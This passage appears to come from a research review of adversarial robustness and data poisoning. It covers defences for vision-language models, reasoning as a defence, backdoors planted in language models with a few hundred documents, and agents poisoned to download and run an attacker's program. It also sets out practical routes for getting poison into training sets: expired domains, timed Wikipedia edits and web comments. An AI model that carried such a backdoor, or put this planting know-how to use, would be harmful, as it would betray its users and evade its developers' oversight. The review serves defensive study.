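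The study also measured how the balance between attacker and defender changed as both used more computation. At any fixed model size, when a developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker had to less than double its own computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Attacks on larger models took more computation, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if they keep increasing both model size and adversarial training. That prediction extrapolates far beyond the classifiers tested, which had fewer than 12 billion parameters, and the balance was worse for the defender when the attack was new.

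### Vision-language models

Repeating the pretraining of a large vision-language model with attacks at every step would take an enormous amount of computation, so most researchers retrain only the image encoder. FARE (2024) trains the encoder to represent an attacked image in the same way as the original. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's answers instead. A small vision-language model describes the original and attacked versions of each photograph. Training makes the first description more likely relative to the second, and teaches the model to give the first description for the attacked image. The researchers then move the encoder into a larger model.

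The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of questions about images. TextVQA requires reading words in the picture. AdvSimplex is an earlier method that did comparatively well.

| Image encoder | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, unaltered | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% |
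| AdvSimplex | 71.0% | 38.4% | 26.1% | 32.1% | 10.0% |
| AdPO | 73.6% | 52.3% | 37.6% | 35.5% | 17.6% |

AdPO loses less than one point of accuracy on ordinary VQAv2 questions, a clear improvement on earlier methods, but it still loses half of its accuracy under adversarial perturbations of 4/255.

Targeted attacks did much worse against AdPO. Liu and colleagues tried to make the model produce one of five chosen sentences, using 20 images for each. The attack succeeded all 100 times with the original encoder and never with AdPO. This doesn't show that such attacks are impossible, because an attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail in all 100 independent attempts about 5% of the time.

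### More computation at answer time

The third remedy is to let a model reason for longer before answering, without changing its parameters. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tried this on two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had instructions to ignore a marked stretch of text in which the attacker could write anything, and it followed them more often when it reasoned for longer. The success rate of many of the attacks fell towards zero with more reasoning, although the researchers had done no adversarial training for these tasks. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 can benefit too.

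OpenAI's method did much less for images. According to McDonald and colleagues, altered photographs fooled OpenAI's vision model 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% of the time with the most reasoning shown. They argue that reasoning helps a model follow an instruction only if the model perceives the input well enough to apply the instruction. If the encoder has already represented a dog as a cat, further reasoning starts from that error. They predict that reasoning adds more robustness to models that already have some.

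The test used the 200 altered photographs and five models. FARE had received light adversarial training, Delta2 much more, and the other three none. The first three models in the table chose from 30 possible answers and the last two from 1,000, so the two groups' results aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Unaltered, direct answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
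|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the adversarially trained models benefited significantly on attacked images. This conclusion depends partly on their strict significance threshold of 0.01. At the more usual 0.05, the gains for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen would also be significant.

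The table has a more serious problem as evidence that reasoning defends against attacks. FARE was 5.5 points worse on attacked images than on unaltered ones, both before and after reasoning. Delta2 had no gap to begin with, because attacks computed on other models didn't fool it at all. Reasoning made both models better at classifying images in general, but their resistance to attacks came from adversarial training.

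A second experiment supports their prediction better, because the attacker had full access to each model. The researchers asked for the shape, colour or texture of an object and told the model to trust an accurate written description over the picture. They varied how often they repeated the description, as a simple substitute for longer reasoning. At 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of attack steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-1.5, but from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. The difference is real, but an attacker with the weights can easily run 63 steps. Some successful attacks on Delta2 also had to make a round ball look more like a cube, much like the invalid images from CIFAR-10.

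Longer reasoning can even make a model less robust. Wu and colleagues found that this happens consistently when an attacker can get at the intermediate reasoning, probably because every additional sentence is another place where the model might write what the attacker wants. A company can avoid some of this risk by hiding the reasoning, but that may not help if the model is an agent that acts while it reasons.

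### Why published defences keep failing

A defence has to withstand every change an attacker is allowed to make, because a single success is enough for the attacker. The team proposing a defence also publishes first, so others can design an adaptive attack against it. Athalye and colleagues designed such attacks in 2018 against defences that had only made the gradient useless to standard attacks. Similarly, McDonald and colleagues note that reasoning protects language models less when attackers use stronger, gradient-based methods.

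Adversarial training has lasted better than most defences, probably because it changes the model rather than adding a separate filter that an attacker could get around. Developers also attack the model throughout training with much the same methods that outsiders later use to test it. Even so, Howe and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained models kept improving smoothly with more computation. A defence that withstands today's attacks may therefore fail when attackers run the same attacks with more computation.

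Researchers who test long reasoning as a defense could repeat the mistake of 2018 and take a lost gradient for robustness. A reasoning model chooses its words one at a time, and those choices break the direct path of gradients from the final answer back to the pixels. If an attack on such a model fails, the model may be robust, or the attacker may have lacked a usable gradient. AdPO doesn't have this problem, so its scores are more likely to hold up. Stronger attacks will probably still lower them somewhat, as they did for nearly all the models that Croce and Hein retested.

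## What poisoned data does to a model, and how little is needed

A few hundred planted documents can give a language model with 13 billion parameters a backdoor, even when it trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of clean text. That result was for a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger. The main experiment on planting a harmful action in an agent used about 240 times as much poisoned text. In another experiment, a planted preference for one company over another mostly faded during post-training. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour they want to plant.

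### Aims and labels

Attackers poison data for different purposes. Some want to make the model worse at everything. Others want it to make one chosen mistake without any trigger, such as recognising a particular person as someone else. Others plant a backdoor, or try to shift what the model tells all its users, as Graf and colleagues did with car makers and vaccines. General damage lowers scores on ordinary tests, but the other attacks may leave them unchanged because they affect only a small part of what the model does.

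Attacks also differ in whether a person checking the data would notice anything wrong. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker labels a picture of a cat "dog". In a clean-label attack, every picture matches its label, but the attacker changes the pixels slightly, using much the same methods as for adversarial inputs. A picture labelled "dog" still looks like a dog to a person, but the model's internal representation of it resembles that of a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures learns to connect the label "dog" with the features of cats. Ilyas and colleagues relied on the same effect when they trained a working classifier on images that looked mislabelled.

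Pretraining text has no separate labels, so the closest equivalent is whether the text looks odd or reads normally. Even searching the training data for the trigger may find nothing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) made a model learn responses to specific prompts that never appeared in its training data.

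### Falling poison rates

In an early experiment, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, trained on only 100 handwritten digits. Adding one carefully computed example, about 1% of the data, raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced backdoors in image networks. Their street-sign classifier misclassified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. In tests on handwritten digits, they poisoned 10% or more of the training images. This is a large share, but they assumed that the attacker trains the model for the victim and can use as much poison as needed.

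The poisoning rate needed fell sharply once researchers attacked models that learn from captioned web images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) needed to poison only 300 images in a dataset of three million (0.01%) to install a backdoor, and only three (0.0001%) to make the model misclassify one particular picture.

*Nightshade* (Shan and colleagues, 2023) is a clean-label attack on image generators, which its creators offered to artists as a deterrent against companies that train on their work without permission. Fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen word, so that a request for a dog might return a cat. Shan and colleagues say so few are enough because few training images show any one concept. The poison's effect depends mainly on how many other pictures of dogs are in the dataset, and much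 less on the dataset's total size.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether an attack's success depends on the rate or the number of poisoned documents. If the rate matters, larger models would be better protected, because an attacker would have to plant more documents in their larger training sets. At 0.1%, an attacker would need to plant 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion, or about 155,000 fairly long documents.

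### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of planted documents fixed while the training set grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions, and they trained three models with each number of documents, for a total of 72.

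The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. A perplexity of 50 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They had every model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

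The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same stage of training, after a similar number of planted documents.

The attack used 250 planted documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model. The attack was no weaker on the 13-billion-parameter model, even though the poisoned share of the training data was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's.

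The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, since any nonsense counts as success, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training the models first. The comparison between model sizes is more important, because it shows that the extra clean text used to train larger models did not weaken this attack.

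### Why the number matters more than the rate

One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so even a large amount of it gives the model few examples that contradict the planted link. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution.

Souly and colleagues studied this more closely in the open Pythia models, whose developers published intermediate versions from training. They continued training a half-trained version with 6.9 billion parameters, adding examples that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

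As an exception, the model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples that the training software processes before it updates the parameters. The researchers suggest that the model has to go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Ten poisoned examples in one batch contribute to only one update, instead of the ten they would contribute to if they were in different batches. An attacker's documents would normally end up scattered across a web-scale dataset, so the attacker would need fewer of them.

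The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples in which it complied after a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, using OpenAI's public service. This attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

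They fitted the GPT-3.5-turbo results with the formula

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate at 80% while n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, b has to rise by about 17%. The number is therefore nearly constant, but not exactly. The researchers warn that other formulas fit about as well, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about datasets with billions of documents.

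Training settings made a bigger difference than dataset size. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the parameters. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value on GPT-3.5-turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker usually can't know this setting, so even a reliable threshold from one experiment would be only a rough guide to another model.

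### General damage follows the rate

For general damage, the share of poison matters more directly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, one clean and one poisoned with random text or sudden changes of language. They compared the perplexity of each pair on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

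If r is the poison rate, their results roughly follow the power law

Δ ≈ C · rᵃ

where C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training.

A simple theory predicts that a should be 2. Suppose a model has only one parameter, θ. Its loss is θ²/2 on clean data, which is lowest at θ = 0, and (θ − 1)²/2 on poison, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − r) · θ²/2 + r · (θ − 1)²/2

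and the minimum is at θ = r. The loss on clean data has then risen from zero to r²/2. Twice as much poison moves the parameter twice as far but does four times the damage, because the clean loss is almost flat near its lowest point.

Halder and colleagues proved that the same happens with any number of parameters if the losses are smooth and clean training has reached a proper minimum. The rise in clean loss is then approximately

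(r²/2) · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

Here g is the difference between the gradients of the poison and the clean data at that minimum. The matrices H and G describe how sharply the training loss and the test loss, respectively, curve around it. The expression depends on r only through the factor r² at the front.

However, the measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time, so at least one assumption must fail for real models. An obvious candidate is the assumption that training reaches the minimum of the loss, because developers stop before that point. The loss then still has a slope, which adds damage proportional to r itself.

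The researchers propose another cause, that some of what a model learns comes from rare but very influential examples. Training for a limited time cuts off part of this learning. With a later cut-off, the model learns more of the clean signal but also more of the poison. In a simplified regression model, the chance that an example's influence exceeds t is t^(−q). If the best cut-off depends on the poison rate, the exponent is 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful and q/(q + 2) when it is scarce relative to the number of parameters. For q = 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5.

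The exponent determines how much removing poisoned data helps. Removing 99% of it reduces the damage by a factor of 10,000 if the exponent is 2, 100 if it is 1, and 10 if it is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues proved these exponents for the regression model and offer the connection to language models as a hypothesis. The fitted power laws don't establish that connection, because the sum of a linear and a quadratic term can also look like a fractional power over a limited range of poison rates. The trend with model size is also uncertain, because the largest model's listed training length is about twice what the paper's formula gives and the exponent changes during training.

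### What clean training removes

To work in the finished model, a backdoor has to survive any later training. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia model on only clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, its language-switching backdoor faded slowly. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier batches, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

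Further training on clean data can even help the attacker in the short run. A freshly poisoned Pythia model sometimes also switched languages after strings that only resembled the trigger, which might reveal the backdoor. Clean training quickly corrected these errors but left much of the backdoor in place.

Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly in some tests. When the researchers put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In another test, they imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't target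 it as precisely.

The 72 models in the main experiment never went through post-training, so nobody knows whether the 250-document backdoor would have survived it. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned a much larger share of the training data, found that backdoors that made a model output gibberish survived post-training, while those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly didn't.

Poison in several training stages can add up, even when each stage seems safe on its own. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 example conversations, 4,500 of which showed the model refusing a harmful request. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 conversations, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean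 pairs of better and worse answers then reduced that rate to nearly zero.

The result changed when the preference data also contained poison. For the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and up to 1% of the preference pairs brought the success rate close to 100%. Poisoning only the preference pairs had the same effect at 2%. Another training method first trains a separate model to score answers. With that method, poisoning even 5% of the preference data had little effect by itself, but it worked when the fine-tuning data was also poisoned.

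These combined tests show that a developer who tests the poison in each dataset separately can underestimate the danger of using the datasets together. They don't quite establish Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. The second stage was itself poisoned, so the tests didn't measure whether a backdoor can return after clean preference training.

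### From gibberish to a harmful action

An attacker can gain much more from an agent that can run commands than from a chatbot that prints nonsense. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether someone who can influence only the pretraining data could make such an agent run a harmful command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, spread over roughly 500,000 short documents. They then used only clean data to post-train each model into an agent that answers requests with terminal commands.

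The planted command would download a program from the attacker and run it. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file location containing a particular company's name. The company's own employees might type such a location in an ordinary request. The table gives results for this trigger at the end of post-training. Each percentage is an average over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

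| Parameters | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Success per single try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the rate over 32 tries because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. The single-try rate is closer to what a user making one request would face. Comparing the two rates also shows that success is concentrated in certain requests. If every try on the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an independent 10.9% chance of success, 97.5% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but only 51.9% did.

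Post-training first made the backdoor more effective, then did little to remove it. Before post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once for 30.2% of requests, because it hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. Training on example answers raised the rate to 92.0%, and the later stages hardly changed it.

Some of the planted documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, and others were sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command. The prose documents produced the results in the table, while the conversations reached only 3.2% on the largest model over 32 tries. A stated fact may carry over better to a conversation format that the model hasn't seen before. The prose documents are also harder to defend against, because they look less suspicious.

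A developer would have had little reason to suspect the poisoned models. After pretraining, they scored within one percentage point of clean models on general benchmarks. The post-trained agents never produced the planted command in response to a standard set of 300 command-line requests without the trigger. Clean models never produced it, even with the trigger.

Hu and colleagues also tried a rare string as the trigger, which an attacker would have to put in something the agent reads. It worked much less often than file locations did. On the largest model, it worked at least once in 32 tries for 10.5% of requests, and in 1.8% of single tries. Some of that gap may come from the requests, because the file-location tests used requests to set up software, which often call for a download anyway, while the researchers excluded such requests from the rare-string tests. They also don't report testing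 the same setup requests with a different company mentioned, so it is less certain that the file-location backdoor stays inactive for everyone else.

### Fewer documents, harder behaviour

The main agent experiment used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250-document attack on much larger models. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded at the end of training in any of their five runs. However, they ran each combination of model and trigger only once. Their documents also averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues planted.

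The run with 2,500 poisoned documents, which contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens, is a fairer comparison with the gibberish experiment. In that run, a 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of individual tries. A similar amount of poison had completely disrupted a 13-billion-parameter model's text in the gibberish experiment. The gibberish models had no post-training, which accounts for part of the difference. The agent also had to reproduce an exact command, in a conversation format it had never seen with the rare string.

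A success rate of 0.07% could be enough for an attacker to get into one computer if thousands of employees use an agent every day. The same rate would be almost useless to an attacker who needs a particular agent to fail at a particular moment.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

The effect of model size differed between experiments. Attack success stayed about the same across model sizes in the gibberish experiment and rose with size in the main agent experiment. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after post-training.

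They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. For each of three pairs of competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side. They planted 40 of these repeatedly in the training data and kept 20 for testing. The test compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how much a poison rate of 0.1% raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the attacker's choice, compared with a clean model of the same size.

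| Parameters | After pretraining | After post-training | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 260 million | +19.6 points | +4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 points | +0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 points | +2.6 points | 14% |

The test was small, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The overall decline is probably real, because the effect also shrank with size when the researchers reworded the planted text.

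The pretraining results fit the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters most. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the planted preference grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, but the largest model also had 20 times as much training text, and so 20 times as much poison. Models of different sizes shifted by nearly the same amount when they had similar amounts of poison. The smallest model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01% and shifted by 9.5 points, while the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 at 0.001% and shifted by 11.1.

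The real conflict is over what happens in post-training. Model size doesn't explain it, because Graf and colleagues' two largest models are similar in size to Hu and colleagues' two smallest. The type of behaviour seems a better explanation. A preference between companies has no trigger, so ordinary conversations in post-training may weaken it even if they never mention those companies. Clean examples seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, and clean practice with terminal commands may even help an agent use the planted command. Nobody has tested both behaviours on the same models with the same post-training, which would be the obvious way to settle this.

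The agent results are also weaker evidence for a simple rule about size than the main table suggests. In single runs with 50,000 planted documents and the rare string, the success rate in 32 tries was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The 20.8% was higher than the rate in any of the three main runs at that size, which had ten times as much poison but also two and a half times as much training text. Either luck strongly affects these experiments, or clean text does dilute this kind of backdoor.

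Other evidence suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. Souly and colleagues note that Bowen and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. However, they planted those backdoors by fine-tuning, which gave them far more control over the data than someone who posts text on the web would have.

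Frontier models are well outside the range tested in these pretraining experiments. The largest poisoned model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while the openly documented Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion. The gibberish attack's 420,000 tokens would make up about 0.000007% of a dataset that size. Souly and colleagues exceeded the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter only for their two smallest model sizes, and went no higher than double. Many developers also finish pretraining with a stage of carefully selected text, and none of these studies tested whether a backdoor survives it. There is no evidence yet that 250 documents would be enough, at any model size, to produce subtle behaviours such as inserting a different security flaw into each program that an agent writes.

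## How planted material gets into a training set

In the experiments on poisoned models, researchers added the poisoned material directly to the training data. An outsider has to get it there through websites, crawlers and filters that other people run. Researchers have found several routes that look cheap and practical, but they tested them without poisoning any public dataset. Some groups now openly try to poison commercial models, and a Russian propaganda network is probably trying to as well. There is some evidence that propaganda reaches web crawls and even training data, but very little evidence that any campaign has changed what a model learned.

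### Replacing the image behind an address

Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for replacing images in an index dataset, because the dataset's maker and later users see different content at the same address. They studied the simplest version, in which the attacker buys expired domains.

To measure the exposure, the researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then calculated the share of images someone could control by spending $1,000 on domains that were for sale. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

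| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images a buyer could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, domains hosting about 0.1% of its images were for sale, because they had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection. At 2023 prices, buying enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost $60.

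An attacker may need to control only a tiny fraction of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They left the captions unchanged, as a real attacker would have to. The model gave a chosen photograph the wrong label in 60% of cases. In a similar test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

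The attack reaches only people who download a dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. People rarely downloaded the billion-image collections in full, but they often used smaller datasets drawn from them, so a replaced image could also turn up in a dataset with a different name.

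Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In CC3M, a dataset of about three million images, they found one domain whose owner and images had both changed. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with at least one changed image, so they could easily have missed a small attack.

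After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish hashes, digital fingerprints that let a developer detect a changed file. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without image hashes.

### Editing an encyclopedia before its snapshot

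Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker times an edit so that the official snapshot copies it before a volunteer removes it.

Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's snapshot process copied articles in a consistent order, and that they could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. About 32% of corrections on English Wikipedia came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into at least 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot.

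Carlini and colleagues calculated the 6.5% figure from public records, without making any edits. It is an average over all articles, so a single well-timed edit would have about a one in fifteen chance of getting into the training set. To plant text in the training copies of 250 articles, an attacker would have to edit about 3,800, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that. The researchers accept that blocks and editing limits would keep the real share well below 6.5%. The attack is more realistic against a few chosen articles, where the attacker can repeat an edit after a volunteer removes it.

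Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed. The researchers estimated higher rates than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English datasets do. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern English training set.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release so trusted editors could correct it first. On English Wikipedia, volunteers catch about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. The paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either suggestion.

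### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker who wants to reach the rest of the web can write on pages that belong to other people. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on an ordinary web page would end up in a training set, using three probabilities:

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them.
2. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers that favoured one company. Text extraction kept 71.9% of these.
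3. They then applied the filters used for Olmo 3. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained. Together that is 5.5%.

The chance for a randomly chosen page is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. At 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the finished dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages.

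Most of the 190,000 pages have no comments. The attacker would skip those and write just over 6,000 comments, which ordinary spam software can manage. Finding suitable pages may be harder. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. If comments on those pages survive as often as comments on the others, an attacker who doesn't want to register would have to search more than 800,000 pages.

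A bigger problem is that the target of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, where the planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 3% as much text. The smallest amount of poison in Graf and colleagues' training experiments was about 26,000 tokens, twice as much as 250 comments, and it moved the smallest model's preference by only three percentage points, even before post-training. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant anything in a model, so an attacker might need many more.

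Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to comment on every page that accepts comments, billions in all, to reach that percentage, so it measures how much of the web is exposed rather than how much anyone could realistically poison.

The filters do little to stop planted comments because they score whole pages, and a short comment barely changes the score of a long article. Planted comments survived curation about as often as natural ones (5.5% against 7.2%). The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds to help them pass the filters. This made no significant difference, which suggests that survival depends mostly on the surrounding page.

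The estimate depends on a simulation. Graf and colleagues posted real comments only on their own test websites, because posting on public sites could have harmed users. Many real sites have spam filters or moderators, and some old discussions no longer accept comments. The crawler also has to revisit the page after the attacker posts. Graf and colleagues tested only one openly published set of filters. A developer who removes comment sections before training would block this route almost completely.

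### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertising networks also let outsiders put text on many websites, but Graf and colleagues found that this route fails. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page before the advertising software has run, so most slots were empty. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that the surrounding page can't read. The researchers didn't study sponsored articles, which the publisher approves and adds directly to the page.

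Loading text through scripts has also kept some propaganda out of Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined websites from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. The sites load their articles this way, so the copies DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same network did not depend on scripts, and a Meta model could reproduce one of them almost word for word.

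Planted text that gets through the filters may still change before training, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues imitated this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted material | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer, without its trigger | 70.0% |
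| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | 1.0% |

Rewriting would therefore destroy most attacks like the gibberish backdoor, but it would preserve many false claims and improve their English. The trigger in these tests was a short artificial string. A company name, the trigger that worked best in Hu and colleagues' experiments with agents, would probably survive rewriting more often because it fits in an ordinary sentence.

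### Post-training data

Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues showed that someone who contributes to post-training data may need to plant fewer than a hundred examples. A contractor who writes example answers could produce that many in a few days. An attacker could also upload a dataset that looks useful to a public repository and wait for developers to include it in a larger collection.

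There is little public evidence of how often attackers poison fine-tuning and preference data. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, lists both as targets but gives no figure for how common attacks are. It also mentions malware that researchers found in May 2026 in a popular model repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. That case shows that attackers use the places where developers look for material, but malware in a download is a different attack from poisoned data. Developers can guard against poisoning more easily here than in web pages, because they can read more of the data and often know who supplied it.

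### Search results are not training data

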